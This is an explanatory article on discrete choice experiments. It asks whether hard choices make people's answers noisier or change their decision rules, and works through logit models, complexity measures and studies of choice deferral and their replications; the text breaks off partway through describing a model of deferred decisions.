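# Do difficult choices make people noisier, or change how they decide?

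## What is the difference between a noisier choice and a different decision rule?

A discrete choice experiment is a survey that repeatedly asks people to pick one option from a small set, called a choice set. The researcher varies the attributes of the options from one question to the next. Economists, marketers and health researchers use these surveys to find out how people trade one good thing against another, for example how much more they would pay for a better campsite.

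People tend to answer harder choice sets less consistently, which could happen for two reasons. They might weigh the options in hard choices exactly as they do in easier ones but make more mistakes. Or they might stop weighing the options and use another procedure, such as declining to choose, keeping what they already have, ignoring some of the attributes, or deciding by a single attribute. The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn values from choices, because mistakes average out with enough data, but more data will not help if the procedure leaves out part of what the respondent cares about.

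### From a survey question to a formula

In *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*, Swait and Adamowicz (1997) asked 280 grocery shoppers sixteen questions each about frozen orange juice. A typical question might offer a four-pack of Minute Maid, grade A and sweetened, at $1.60 a unit; a single unit of Old South, grade C and unsweetened, at $1.30; and a single unit of sweetened grade C juice at $1.00. The $1.00 juice appeared in every question. Some questions also included an opt-out, the option to buy nothing.

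To analyse such answers, researchers usually start from random utility. Each option i has a utility U_i for the respondent, made up of a part V_i that depends on the attributes and a random part ε_i:

U_i = V_i + ε_i, where V_i = β_1·x_i1 + β_2·x_i2 + …

Here x_i1 is the level of attribute 1 in option i (its price, say) and β_1 is the weight of that attribute. The respondent picks the option with the highest U. If the random parts are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that makes the algebra come out neatly, then the probability of picking option i is

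P(i) = exp(μV_i) / Σ exp(μV_j)

with the sum running over all the options in the set. This is the logit model. The number μ is the scale. The variance of the random part is π²/(6μ²), so a lower scale means noisier choices. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, works out the extremes: as μ goes to zero every option becomes equally likely, whatever its attributes, and as μ grows without limit the best option wins every time. An analyst can estimate only the products μβ, so the usual practice is to set μ to 1, and this makes a change in noise hard to tell from a proportional change in every weight.

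The economist Daniel McFadden applied the logit model to travel in the early 1970s, and he describes a test of it in Access Magazine. San Francisco's new BART railway was officially forecast to carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team modelled the choices of individual travellers and forecast 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He says the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would keep using buses. So a logit model can predict a total accurately even if it doesn't correctly describe how people decide.

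ε may reflect inconsistency within a person or differences between people that the analyst has not measured. Si (2026) gives an example in *Is Complexity the Problem?*. If 60% of answers favour A over B, perhaps everybody picks A with probability 0.6, or perhaps 60% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B, in which case nobody is noisy.

### The two hypotheses

Under the noise hypothesis, a question's difficulty, C, affects only the scale, which becomes a function μ(C) that falls as questions get harder. The weights β stay the same. In *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, Swait and Adamowicz (1999) let complexity act only through the random part of utility. They reason that telling options apart takes mental effort, which people ration across all the decisions they face, and that a given amount of effort is less effective on a more complex task. With no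 effort, all J options look alike and each has a 1/J chance of being chosen. Swait and Adamowicz caution that their model keeps a compensatory rule, although psychologists had long suggested that people change strategy when choices get complex.

Under the rule-change hypothesis, the weights depend on difficulty, written as β_k(C), and do not all change in proportion. Some may become zero, which is how a logit model represents a respondent who ignores an attribute. An opt-out or status quo option may also gain a constant that grows with difficulty, representing a tendency to avoid choosing that is unrelated to the products on offer. The orange-juice study used this approach in a model that lets respondents move between several sets of weights during the survey. Swait and Adamowicz would interpret a set with nonzero weights only on the brands as a purely brand-based strategy.

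*A Random Rule Model* (2026) replaces the single weighted sum with a mixture of rules for choosing between lotteries, and each rule's share depends on the pair of lotteries. In the fitted model, the share of a rule based on regret is highest where the trade-offs are simplest and drops nearly to zero where they are complex, while the share of a rule based on salience rises. These shares are inferred by fitting the model to people's choices, which is weaker evidence than watching people apply a rule would be.

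The two hypotheses can predict different shares for the same product. For example, product A is 1 point better than product B on quality, which has a weight of 2, and 1.8 points worse on price, which has a weight of 1. A's advantage in utility is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1.8 = 0.2. At a scale of 1, the logit formula gives A a share of 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55%. If choices become noisier and the scale halves, A's share falls to 52.5%. If respondents instead switch to buying whatever is best on quality, A's share rises to 100%.

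Halving the scale has the same effect as cutting the weights from 2 and 1 to 1 and 0.5, so a point of quality is still worth two points of price. In a choice between two options, added noise can therefore only lower A's share towards 50%, never below it. A change of rule can raise the share or lower it, even to zero if everyone decides on price alone.

A rise in opt-outs is harder to interpret, because noise alone can cause it. Suppose respondents can also answer "neither", with a utility 1 below B's. The logit formula gives "neither" 14% at full scale and 22% at half scale. More people opt out, even though opting out has become no more attractive to them, because noise pulls all three shares towards a third. Noise alone can't explain a rise past a third, or a rise where "neither" was already the most popular answer.

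### What makes a choice difficult

Researchers call choices difficult for at least three reasons, which they do not always distinguish. A choice may involve a lot of information, with many options or many attributes. It may involve conflict, meaning that each option has large advantages over the other. Or it may be a near tie, with options of almost equal overall value to the person choosing.

A near tie need not involve any conflict. If A cost the same as B and were better on quality by only 0.1 points, the difference in utility would again be 0.2, and the logit formula would again give A a 55% chance of being chosen. But it would be easy to see that A is better, because B would have no advantage. In the original pair, the difference of 0.2 is A's advantage of 2 minus B's advantage of 1.8.

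Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, quantify this contrast by dividing the difference in total value by the sum of the absolute value differences on each attribute. The easy pair scores 0.2/0.2 = 1, the maximum, and the conflicted pair scores 0.2/3.8, or about 0.05. The ratio also partly reflects how much information a choice involves. In one of their examples, an option is better by 7 on one attribute, worse by 8 on a second and better by 4 on a third, so it is better by 3 overall and scores 3/19. Another option is also better by 3 overall, but it is equal on one attribute, worse by 1 on another and better by 4 on the last. It scores 3/5 and should be much easier to judge.

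They tested the measure on phone plans. Comparing a plan at $10.95 a month and $4.45 a gigabyte with one at $11 and $3.45 takes little thought, but comparing it with one at $32 and $1.60 takes arithmetic. Participants chose for a customer whose budget and data use they knew, so every question had a right answer. Each participant answered some questions twice. People contradicted their earlier choice about 5% of the time when one plan was better on nearly every count, and more than four times as often at the lowest ratios. The relationship held when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in value, so closeness in value alone does not explain it.

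None of this requires a different decision rule. In their model, conflict makes a choice between two options noisier without biasing it, and the better option is still more likely to be chosen. The model differs from a logit model with one fixed scale, which assumes the same amount of noise for the easy pair and the conflicted pair, but it still explains the effect of conflict as noise.

In both of their papers, Swait and Adamowicz instead measure difficulty by entropy, −Σ P_j ln P_j, which expresses how evenly the predicted choice probabilities are spread over the set. Entropy is zero when one option is certain to be chosen and reaches its maximum, ln J, when all J options are equally likely. A longer list of options or a near tie can raise it, but conflict affects it only through the probabilities. The easy pair and the conflicted pair both have an entropy of 0.688, just under the maximum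 of 0.693 for two options. An effect of entropy therefore does not show that conflict caused the effect.

Behavioural signs of difficulty can also conflict. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) compare the randomness of choices, people's confidence that they picked the better option, and the value they can expect from choosing. They prove that, without further assumptions, the ranking of two situations on any two of these measures does not determine their ranking on the third. For example, a person may choose less randomly and more confidently but still do worse, because the mistakes that remain are the ones that lose the most value.

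### The rules applied to the same pair

A compensatory rule weighs all the attributes, so a strength on one can make up for a weakness on another. The standard example adds up the weighted attributes, as V does. Without noise, it picks A by a margin of 0.2. The lexicographic rule picks the option that is best on the most important attribute and uses the next attribute only to break a tie. If quality comes first, it also picks A. The two rules lead to different choices if A's disadvantage on price grows from 1.8 to 2.5. People who weigh both attributes then prefer B, while people who go by quality still buy A, as they would at any price.

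Elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, is a decision rule that includes chance. The chooser draws one desirable feature at random, with more valuable features more likely to be drawn, eliminates every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. Features that all the options share don't affect the choice. For two options, the lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give the probability of choosing A as the value of A's unique features divided by the total value of both options' unique features. If A's extra quality is worth 2 and B's lower price is worth 1.8, the probability of choosing A is 2/3.8, or 52.6%.

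The logit formula gives almost exactly the same share at half scale, so on this pair an entirely different procedure would look like a little extra noise. Raising A's price hardly helps to tell the two apart, as the table of A's shares shows, but the easy near tie does help.

| Rule | Conflicted near tie (quality +1, price 1.8 worse) | Easy near tie (quality +0.1, same price) | Dearer A (quality +1, price 2.5 worse) |
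| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, no noise | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Logit, scale 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 37.8% |
| Logit, scale 0.5 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Lexicographic, quality first | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lexicographic, price first | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Elimination by aspects | 52.6% | 100% | 44.4% |

In the easy pair, B has no feature that A lacks, so elimination by aspects always chooses A. The slides give the example of a holiday in Paris or Rome, where each is equally likely to be chosen. Adding one dollar to Paris barely changes the odds against Rome, but Paris plus one dollar is always chosen over Paris alone.

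Decision rules can also differ only by degree. In 1991 Bockenholt et al. described a chooser who adds up attribute differences one at a time and stops once the running total reaches a threshold in favour of either option. A high threshold makes the chooser consider most or all of the attributes, while a low one mimics the lexicographic rule. If the chooser is considering the more expensive A and starts with quality, the running total begins at 2 in A's favour. With a threshold of 1.5, the chooser stops there and picks A. With a threshold of 3, the chooser goes on to price, which brings the total to 0.5 in B's favour. A respondent who lowers the threshold on hard questions would therefore switch from B to A while valuing quality and price exactly as before, and an analyst who fitted a logit model to the answers would find that price had lost weight.

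## How much can noise alone explain?

The noise hypothesis rests on a theory about people who know what they want but are not very good at finding it. *Rational Choice under an Imperfect Ability to Choose* (De Palma, Myers and Papageorgiou, 1994) describes someone who cannot compare all possible allocations of a budget at once. Instead, the person keeps adjusting the current allocation towards higher utility. Some of these adjustments are mistakes, and people with a lower "ability to choose" make larger ones.

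In a logit model, the two extremes of the scale correspond to having no ability to choose and having perfect ability. Swait and Adamowicz, who built on the theory, point out that it implies people with identical tastes can make widely different choices just because some are better at choosing.

The lecture slides *The Musgrave Lecture* work out what happens between the extremes. Write q for the ability to choose, u_i for the utility of option i, p_i for the probability of choosing it, and V for the utility the person can expect, Σ p_i u_i. Then

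∂p_i/∂q = p_i (u_i − V)

When ability falls, the person chooses every option with a utility below V more often and every option above V less often. V is the utility the person gets on average, so an option can gain from noise without being the worst in the set.

### Studies that let only the noise vary

Swait and Adamowicz tested the theory on ten data sets, with between 567 and 13,955 choices in each. Four recorded real choices, such as which yogurt people bought and how they travelled to work in São Paulo. The other six came from surveys about flats, moose-hunting sites, orange juice and campsites. The scale in their model depends on entropy, H:

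μ(H) = exp(θ_1 H + θ_2 H²)

If θ_1 and θ_2 are both zero, difficulty has no effect on noise. Swait and Adamowicz rejected this hypothesis in eight of the ten data sets.

It would be easy to conclude that difficulty changes the noise and leaves people's tastes alone. But the model holds the weights β constant by assumption, so it could not have found a change in them. Swait and Adamowicz say themselves that some of the effect they attribute to scale might really come from differences in taste. (Their latent-class model of the orange-juice choices drops the assumption.)

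The size of the effect also varies a lot. For yogurt, letting the scale vary improved the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits, by 68 points over 1,641 choices. For campsites in western Canada, the improvement was 5 points over 13,955 choices, which is statistically detectable but tiny.

The direction of the effect is a bigger problem for the simple idea that harder questions produce noisier answers. In four data sets, the variance of the noise rose with entropy and then fell. In the other four, it fell steadily as entropy rose. The orange-juice estimates imply a scale of 1 at zero entropy, 0.42 at an entropy of 0.54, and 1.8 at an entropy of 1.25, close to the maximum of 1.386 for four options. A higher scale means less noise, so the model estimated the least noise where the options were closest to equally likely.

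Swait and Adamowicz suggest that errors may shrink in difficult choices because people try harder or because the options really are alike. A change of decision rule could have the same effect. If most respondents settled near ties by brand, their answers would agree much more than the small differences in utility predict, and a logit model with fixed weights could fit this only by raising the scale. Simplifying rules could also lower the scale if people adopted different ones, which Swait and Adamowicz give as one reason for including H² in the formula. Changes of rule can therefore raise or lower the estimated noise.

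Willingness to pay offers a better check. The amount a traveller will pay to save an hour is the weight on time divided by the weight on cost, so the scale cancels out. *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates* describes a travel survey that systematically varied five features of its own design, as well as the travel times and costs on offer. All five features changed how consistently people chose, but the study found no systematic effect on willingness to pay, as the noise hypothesis predicts. If most people had stopped looking at cost in the harder versions, their apparent willingness to pay should have risen. The check would still miss a change of rule in which some people ignored cost and about as many ignored time.

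Other researchers have studied which kind of difficulty matters. In *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, Chung, Boyer and Han (2011) let the scale depend on the number of options and the number of questions. In *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice*, Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2001) compared this kind of difficulty with the difficulty of the trade-offs. Their choice sets had three, four, five or seven options with three or seven attributes. They measured accuracy as the utility a person gains over choosing at random, divided by the largest possible gain.

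The number of options and attributes had no significant effect on accuracy, but trade-offs did. Conlon and colleagues think people put in more effort when a question contains more information, because they can see that at a glance, but don't adjust enough for trade-offs, which are harder to notice in advance.

This model, too, assumes that each respondent uses the same weights in every question. Conlon and colleagues also mention that the random term can represent preference uncertainty and evaluation errors, or approximate another decision rule.

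### Noise that looks like risk aversion

A survey about campsites has no right answers, so a researcher can't count mistakes. *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity* (Enke and Shubatt, 2023) avoided this problem by asking 1,148 people which lottery would pay more on average if a computer ran it 100,000 times. Participants could earn $10 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so it didn't matter whether they liked taking risks. The average error rate across 2,220 problems was 27%.

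Enke and Shubatt then looked for features of the problems that predicted errors. They used a statistical procedure to find the most predictive of 46 candidates, and built a simpler index of the predicted error rate from a handful of them. The index rises when neither lottery is at least as good as the other throughout, when the payouts are large, when there are more possible outcomes, and when some outcomes are losses.

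The most important feature by far is one they call excess dissimilarity. It is calculated by lining up the outcomes of the two lotteries from worst to best, adding up the gaps between them (weighted by probability), and subtracting the difference in average payout. In one of their examples, lottery A pays $20 with probability 80% and lottery B pays $21 with probability 70%, so A is worth $16 on average and B $14.70. The gaps add up to $2.70, so the excess dissimilarity is 2.70 − 1.30 = 1.40. If B instead pays $70 with probability 21%, it is still worth $14.70 on average, but the gaps add up to $22.30 and the excess dissimilarity is 21. The index therefore predicts more errors in the second comparison, although the difference in average payout is the same.

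To use the index on ordinary choices, Enke and Shubatt must assume that whatever makes it hard to compare average payouts also makes it hard to work out which lottery you prefer. They checked this by asking people how sure they were about their choices. People's average doubt about a problem correlated with the index at 0.49.

They applied the index to about a million decisions on roughly 11,000 problems, most of them from an existing data set. Participants in that data set faced each problem five times in a row. Between the simplest and the most complex problems, the share of people who contradicted themselves at least once rose by 35 percentage points, and the share of choices that went to the lottery with the higher average payout fell by 39 points.

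Enke and Shubatt found that people chose complex lotteries less often than simple ones when the alternative was a smaller sure payment, and more often when it was a larger one. Both changes move the choices towards 50%, as noise would. If people were avoiding complex lotteries because they disliked them, they should have chosen them less often in both cases.

The extra noise in complex choices can make people look more cautious than they are. Suppose someone who cares only about average payouts is offered a lottery that is better than a sure $10. They might take it 90% of the time if it is simple and 65% of the time if it is complex. A researcher who assumed constant noise would conclude that they disliked the complexity, or the larger spread of payouts that often comes with it. If the lottery were worse than the sure payment, the same noise might make them take it 35% of the time instead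 of 10%, and they would seem to enjoy risk.

Enke and Shubatt found this pattern when they estimated a common measure of risk attitudes, on which 1 means indifference to risk and lower values mean risk aversion. Their estimate was 0.77 when they used only problems where the lottery was better on average than the sure payment, and 1.04 when they used only problems where it was worse. Most experiments on lotteries use problems of the first kind, so they suspect that the literature overstates people's aversion to small risks, though they don't claim that all risk aversion is noise.

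They also measured how much a model's fit improves when noise varies with complexity. A model in which people maximise average payout with constant noise explained 46% of the variation in choice rates across problems. Letting the noise depend on complexity raised this to 60%. Prospect theory, a standard model in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains, explained 58% with constant noise and 69% with noise that depended on complexity. Adding variable noise to the first model therefore improved its fit slightly more than adding all of prospect theory's distortions, but the distortions still explained a further 9 percentage points once noise could vary.

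These results give the noise hypothesis its best support, because people who contradict themselves on identical problems can't all be following fixed rules. Some may have varied their answers on purpose, which Enke and Shubatt allow for. The experiments required everyone to pick a lottery, so they can't show whether people would have declined the complex problems.

### Why trade-offs make people noisy

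Excess dissimilarity is closely related to Shubatt and Yang's ratio, which divides the difference in total value by the sum of the differences on each attribute. Even when the difference in value stays the same, they say, a trade-off is hard because people may be unsure how much each attribute matters to them, or may find it difficult to add up the advantages and disadvantages even if they are sure.

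In their model, a person deciding between two options receives a noisy signal about which is better, but not about how much better it is. The signal is more precise when the ratio is higher. Their model and the logit model therefore make different predictions if every difference doubles. In the conflicted pair from earlier, A's advantage of 2 on quality and disadvantage of 1.8 on price gave it a logit share of 55%. If the differences double to 4 and 3.6, the logit share rises to 60%. Shubatt and Yang's model predicts no change, because the ratio stays the same (0.2/3.8 = 0.4/7.6).

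Shubatt and Yang also studied nearly 10,000 distinct choices between lotteries and 1,097 between payments at different dates. In the problems about dates, people contradicted themselves about 5% of the time at the highest ratios and about four times as often at the lowest. For lotteries, the rate rose from 16% to nearly 30%. People also took longer and felt less sure at low ratios. As with the phone plans, these relationships held when they controlled for the difference in value, although here they had to estimate that difference.

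Their model captured more than 90% of the predictable variation in choices about lotteries and dates. For those choices, a neural network combined with other models set the benchmark for what was predictable. Noise explained less for phone plans, where the model captured 70%. The phone plans are the most similar to a discrete choice experiment, so that result is the most relevant to surveys.

Some of the remainder seems to come from changes in the weights people give to attributes. Shubatt and Yang also fitted a model of relative thinking, in which a given difference on an attribute counts for less when the options are further apart on that attribute. It explained 34% of the total variation in choices between phone plans, and their own model explained 36%. Together they explained 42%, so each model explains some variation that the other does not.

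### Noise that looks like avoidance

Noise alone can also raise the share of opt-outs, as the example of the "neither" answer showed, but only up to a point. If two products each have a utility of 1 and an opt-out has a utility of −1, people choose the opt-out 6% of the time at a scale of 1, 16% at half that scale and 23% at a quarter of it. More noise can push this share close to a third, but not above it.

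If difficulty pushes the opt-out's share above 1/J, where J is the number of answers including the opt-out, something other than noise is at work. Noise also has trouble explaining a large rise in opt-outs when the difficulty comes from adding attractive options. With four products worth 1 each instead of two, the ceiling drops from a third to a fifth. The opt-out's share at a scale of 1 also drops, from 6.3% to 3.3%, because there are more good products to choose from. The scale would have to fall by about a third just to bring the share back to 6.3%.

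However, the ceiling holds at every scale only if the opt-out's utility is no higher than the unweighted average of all the utilities in the set. Suppose the two products have utilities of 2 and −4, and the opt-out has a utility of 1. The opt-out is then the second-best answer, so adding noise at first moves people to it from the best product. Halving the scale raises the opt-out's share from 27% to 37%.

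Differences between people cause a similar problem. Suppose a fifth of respondents dislike both products so much that they always opt out, while everyone else has the original utilities of 1, 1 and −1. Cutting the scale to a quarter of its original value then raises the overall share of opt-outs above a third, although nobody has changed their decision rule.

| Scale | Opt-out is the worst answer (1, 1, −1) | Opt-out is second best (2, −4, 1) | One in five always opts out |
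| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% | 27% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 37% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 39% | 39% |

A share below the ceiling doesn't prove that noise is responsible either. If we add 1 to the opt-out's utility in the first column, to represent a growing wish to avoid the question, its share also rises from 6% to 16%.

The choices of people who did pick a product can help distinguish more noise from a stronger preference for opting out. Suppose the products are worth 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 each. At a scale of 1, 73% of those who choose a product choose the better one. If noise increases so that the scale halves, this share falls to 62%. If only the preference for opting out increases, it stays at 73%.

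All of this assumes the kind of noise in a logit model. In Shubatt and Yang's model, noise can systematically favour one option when there are more than two. They give the example of a person who can see that y is better than z but has no idea how x compares with either. Knowing that y is better than z gives the person a reason to think well of y, so they pick it every time, even if x is the best.

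Now suppose y is the opt-out, z is a product that is clearly not worth having, and x is a good product that is very hard to evaluate. The person will opt out every time. This puts the opt-out's share far above a third, even though the person's goals and method haven't changed.

### Leaning towards a default

The person in that example relies on an expectation to make up for missing information. Economists use the same idea to explain how people answer when they are unsure how much they value something. They call this doubt cognitive uncertainty, and they measure it by asking people how likely they are to have made the right choice. In Enke and Shubatt's task with right answers, people thought they had an 18% chance of being wrong on average, but their actual error rate was 27%. They still tended to know which problems were harder, with a correlation of 0.49 between the two rates across problems.

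A simple version of the theory treats an answer as a weighted average:

answer = λ × (what the person makes of the options) + (1 − λ) × default

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and it falls as the person becomes less sure. If the default is $5 and λ is 0.5, someone who values an item at $9 will say $7 on average, and someone who values it at $1 will say $3. Their answers differ by only $4, although their true values differ by $8. This weaker response to true values is called behavioural attenuation.

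Enke and Shubatt looked for such a tendency by changing people's expectations about which of two lotteries was better. The change had a larger effect on more complex problems, as the theory predicts. This difference was statistically significant at the 5% level with a complexity index based on how hard people found the problems, but only at the 10% level with one based on actual errors.

Shubatt and Yang tested the theory with valuations. They offered 151 people lotteries such as a 19% chance of $23.50 and a 94% chance of $4.75, which are both worth about $4.47 on average. When people chose between lotteries like these directly, they usually took the safer one. But when they valued each lottery by comparing it with a list of sure payments, they valued the riskier one more highly. Shubatt and Yang argue that the riskier lottery is hard to compare with cash, so its valuation moves towards the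 middle of the range from $0 to $23.50. The safer lottery is easier to compare with cash, and the middle of its range is much lower.

The researchers then replaced the sure payments with different chances of winning $24. This made the long shot easier to value than the safer lottery, and people now valued the safer lottery more highly. A fixed liking for long shots could not explain this switch. On average, people reported 56% more uncertainty about the long shots than about the safer lotteries when valuing them in cash, but 16% less when valuing them in probabilities.

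Whether this counts as noise or as a rule depends on the default. If the default is to consider two options equally good, a lower λ shrinks the weight of every attribute by the same proportion. People still choose the better option more than half the time, so it makes sense to call this noise.

But the default may favour one of the answers. Suppose a new policy is better for someone than the status quo by 1, but before looking at the details they expect it to be worse by 1. At λ = 0.8, their estimate of its advantage averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so they will usually choose the policy. If the question is harder and λ falls to 0.3, the estimate averages −0.4, and they will usually keep the status quo.

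Noise still causes the effect, and the person still gives the attributes the same relative weights, unlike someone who has stopped considering one of them. But in a logit model the effect appears as a constant in favour of the status quo that grows with difficulty, and collecting more answers won't average it away. For a researcher trying to learn what people value, it has the same consequences as a rule of keeping the status quo when in doubt.

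## Do people put off or refuse a choice when it is hard?

Someone who can't decide between two products can choose neither, rather than guess or fall back on a default. Berens and Funke (2020), in *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral as two forms of decision avoidance*, distinguish putting a choice off until later from turning both options down. Most laboratory studies are about putting a choice off, which psychologists call deferral. Participants defer by answering that they would wait, look for other options or gather more information. An opt-out in a discrete choice experiment mixes the two, because someone who picks "none of these" may mean "not yet" or "no".

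The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop to buy his children an encyclopedia. The shop had two attractive ones, he found it hard to choose between them, and he bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) retell the story in *Reason-based choice* because it is hard to explain if people choose by value. If he preferred either encyclopedia to none, the presence of the other shouldn't have changed that.

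### Two good options and no purchase

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, tested the anecdote in experiments, which Shafir and colleagues describe in detail. In one, participants first looked through a list of 12 gambles. Some then chose between a 65% chance of $15 and a 30% chance of $35, so they had to trade probability against payout. Others chose between a 65% chance of $15 and a 65% chance of $14, where the first gamble dominates the second, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Before choosing, everybody could pay $1 to add a random gamble from the list.

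A parallel experiment used student flats. One flat cost $290 a month and was 25 minutes from campus. The alternative was either $350 and 7 minutes away, which created a trade-off, or $330 and also 25 minutes away, which made the first flat clearly better. Participants could ask to see another option, but they risked losing the flats they had already found. On average across the gambles and the flats, people asked for another option 64% of the time when they faced a trade-off and 40% of the time when one option dominated.

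People searched for another option much more often when the ones they had involved a trade-off. People who choose by fixed values should not do this, because they search only if the expected value of searching exceeds the value of the best option they already have. The 65% chance of $15 was available in both conditions, so the best available option was at least as good in the trade-off condition, and people there had no more to gain from another draw.

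Tversky and Shafir also asked students to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale of CD players. Three groups, of 121, 124 and 62 students, each saw a different offer.

| On offer | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sony, on sale at $99 | 66% | not offered | 34% |
| Sony at $99 and a top-of-the-line Aiwa, on sale at $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony at $99 and an inferior Aiwa at its regular $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

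Adding the good Aiwa raised the share who waited from 34% to 46%. This violates regularity, the condition that adding an option can't increase the share who choose an existing one. Someone who would rather buy the Sony than wait might switch to the Aiwa when it is added, but has no reason to switch to waiting. A logit model with fixed values and constant noise predicts that adding an Aiwa as attractive as the Sony would cut the share who waited to about 20%. Extra noise could raise this share towards a third, but not to 46% unless students differed a lot in how keen they were to wait.

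A second bargain might have taught the students, for example, that good deals on CD players are common and waiting is safe. That can't explain the result for gambles and flats, where participants had already seen everything they might find. Tversky and Shafir also ran a version with real rewards and no option to wait. They paid 80 students $1.50 to fill in a questionnaire, then offered half of them a metal pen worth a little over $2 in exchange for the money. In this group, 25% kept the money. The other half could exchange the money for the same pen or for two plastic ones, and 53% kept the money.

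Shafir and colleagues think that people facing a hard choice look for a reason to justify picking one option over the other. An inferior alternative gives them such a reason, and an equally good alternative takes it away. On this account, people do change how they decide when a choice is hard, because whether they choose at all depends on how the options compare and not only on how good the best one is.

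### Trade-offs or near ties?

Unlike the easy pairs, the high-conflict pairs involved a trade-off, and neither option was clearly better overall. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, ran seven studies to find out which of these makes people defer, and concluded that people defer when the options are close in overall attractiveness.

In the first study, 190 students considered speakers, answering machines, laptops and electric shavers. They saw one product alone, with a worse one, or with an equally attractive one that differed from it on two or four features. Adding an equally attractive product made students 11 percentage points more likely to put off buying, on average. If trade-offs were the cause, products that differed on four features should have had a larger effect than those that differed on two, but Dhar found no significant difference. Adding a worse product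 made students 14 percentage points more likely to buy. Reduced conflict can't explain this, because choosing whether to buy a single product involves no conflict between products.

The second study tested whether people defer because the choice set changes what they expect to find by searching further. All 300 participants looked over the same five products before they saw their own choice set, so they couldn't learn from the set what else was on the market. Deferral still followed the same pattern. With laptops, for example, 32% of people deferred when they saw one, 46% to 48% when they saw two good ones, and 12% when the second was inferior. The groups also had similar expectations of finding another sale.

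In Dhar's third study, 30 students thought aloud as they decided. They deferred 44% of choices between equally attractive options and 22% of choices where one option was clearly better. In the close choices, students who deferred voiced more thoughts than those who chose (5.2 against 4.2 on average) and divided their favourable thoughts almost evenly between the options. So these students deferred because they had weighed the options and found them about equal, not to avoid the effort of weighing them.

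The other four studies changed the task and kept the products the same:

- Rating how much every feature of two options counted for or against them made the options seem closer in attractiveness, and deferral rose by 17 points.
- Letting people take both options reduced deferral by 21 points. Dhar reads this as evidence against search, since someone hoping for a better offer would still hold out. But two cassette tapes are presumably worth more than one, which could increase purchases without anybody having been undecided.
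- Practice at putting a dollar value on features, such as an extra outgoing message on an answering machine, reduced deferral by 15 points when the options were close.
- The same practice made no significant difference when one option dominated the other.

The results on practice suggest that the closeness of the options matters because people are unsure of their own preferences. Dhar points out that nobody should hesitate between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus a dollar, even though the two are close in value.

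Dhar's evidence against an effect of trade-offs is weaker than his evidence for an effect of closeness. He found no difference between two and four trade-offs, but with about 50 people in each group, he could have missed a modest one. He also judged options to be equally attractive by comparing average ratings from a separate group of students. Two products can have the same average rating when half the students strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other, and then few students face a near tie.

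*The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* (Dhar and Nowlis, 1999) reports five studies in which time pressure made people defer less when conflict was high, but not when it was low. Dhar and Nowlis explain this by hurried people's use of noncompensatory rules, such as the lexicographic rule. For example, someone who simply buys the cheaper of two products has no conflict left to resolve. Hurried people also gave more weight to features that only one option had, so time pressure reduced deferral when the options had different good features and the same bad ones, but not when they had different bad features and the same good ones.

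If this is right, deferring a hard choice and simplifying it are substitutes. When few people opt out of a survey's hard questions, they may have weighed everything carefully or they may have used a shortcut.

### Forty replications

In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) reexamined the published data and then ran 40 direct and conceptual replications with 26,703 participants in total. The replications averaged about 670 participants each, while the main comparison of CD players had 245. Simonson had contributed to the earlier research by co-writing *Reason-based choice* and co-supervising Dhar's dissertation.

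Evangelidis and colleagues tested three claims. Tversky and Shafir, and later Dhar, had reported that people defer more when they face two options with a trade-off than when they face one option alone. Tversky and Shafir had also reported that people defer more when two options involve a trade-off than when one option dominates the other. Luce had reported in 1998 that people may defer more when the trade-offs between several options are difficult than when they are easy. Evangelidis and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the replicability of this work, and that further research is needed to reveal a robust link between manipulations of conflict and deferral.

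That conclusion applies to the three comparisons taken together, and it doesn't rule out that some people behave as Schelling did. But the re-examined experiments are the ones that contradict fixed values. They found that people become less willing to choose when a good option is added, and more willing when a bad option replaces a good one. Both findings rest on small samples, and much larger samples have not reliably supported them. The three comparisons don't include Dhar's studies of changed tasks or the work on time pressure. But those studies come from the same period and also manipulated how close or conflicted two options seemed, so it would be unwise to rely on them heavily.

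Dhar and Simonson argued in 2003 that adding a no-choice option takes more choices away from middling options than from extreme ones, because people who are forced to choose settle for a compromise. In a forthcoming commentary, Evangelidis reports nine pre-registered replications that support only some of Dhar and Simonson's hypotheses. Adding a no-choice option did not systematically draw choices away from particular alternatives. This suggests that including one in a survey need not distort the comparison between products.

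### Running out of time

The original results, even if they were solid, wouldn't show that people switch to a different rule, because a single process could produce both choices and deferrals. *The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) proposes such a process. The person thinks about one attribute at a time, and each thought adds to a running preference total for every option. The person chooses the first option whose total reaches a threshold Q, or defers if none has reached it by a time limit T.

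The preference for option i at moment t is

P_i(t) = d·P_i(t−1) − l·Σ P_k(t−1) + V_j(x_ij) + ε_i

where the sum runs over the other options. V_j(x_ij) is the value of the attribute j that the person is thinking about. The number d sets how much of the earlier preference survives from one moment to the next, l sets how strongly the options suppress one another, and ε_i is noise.

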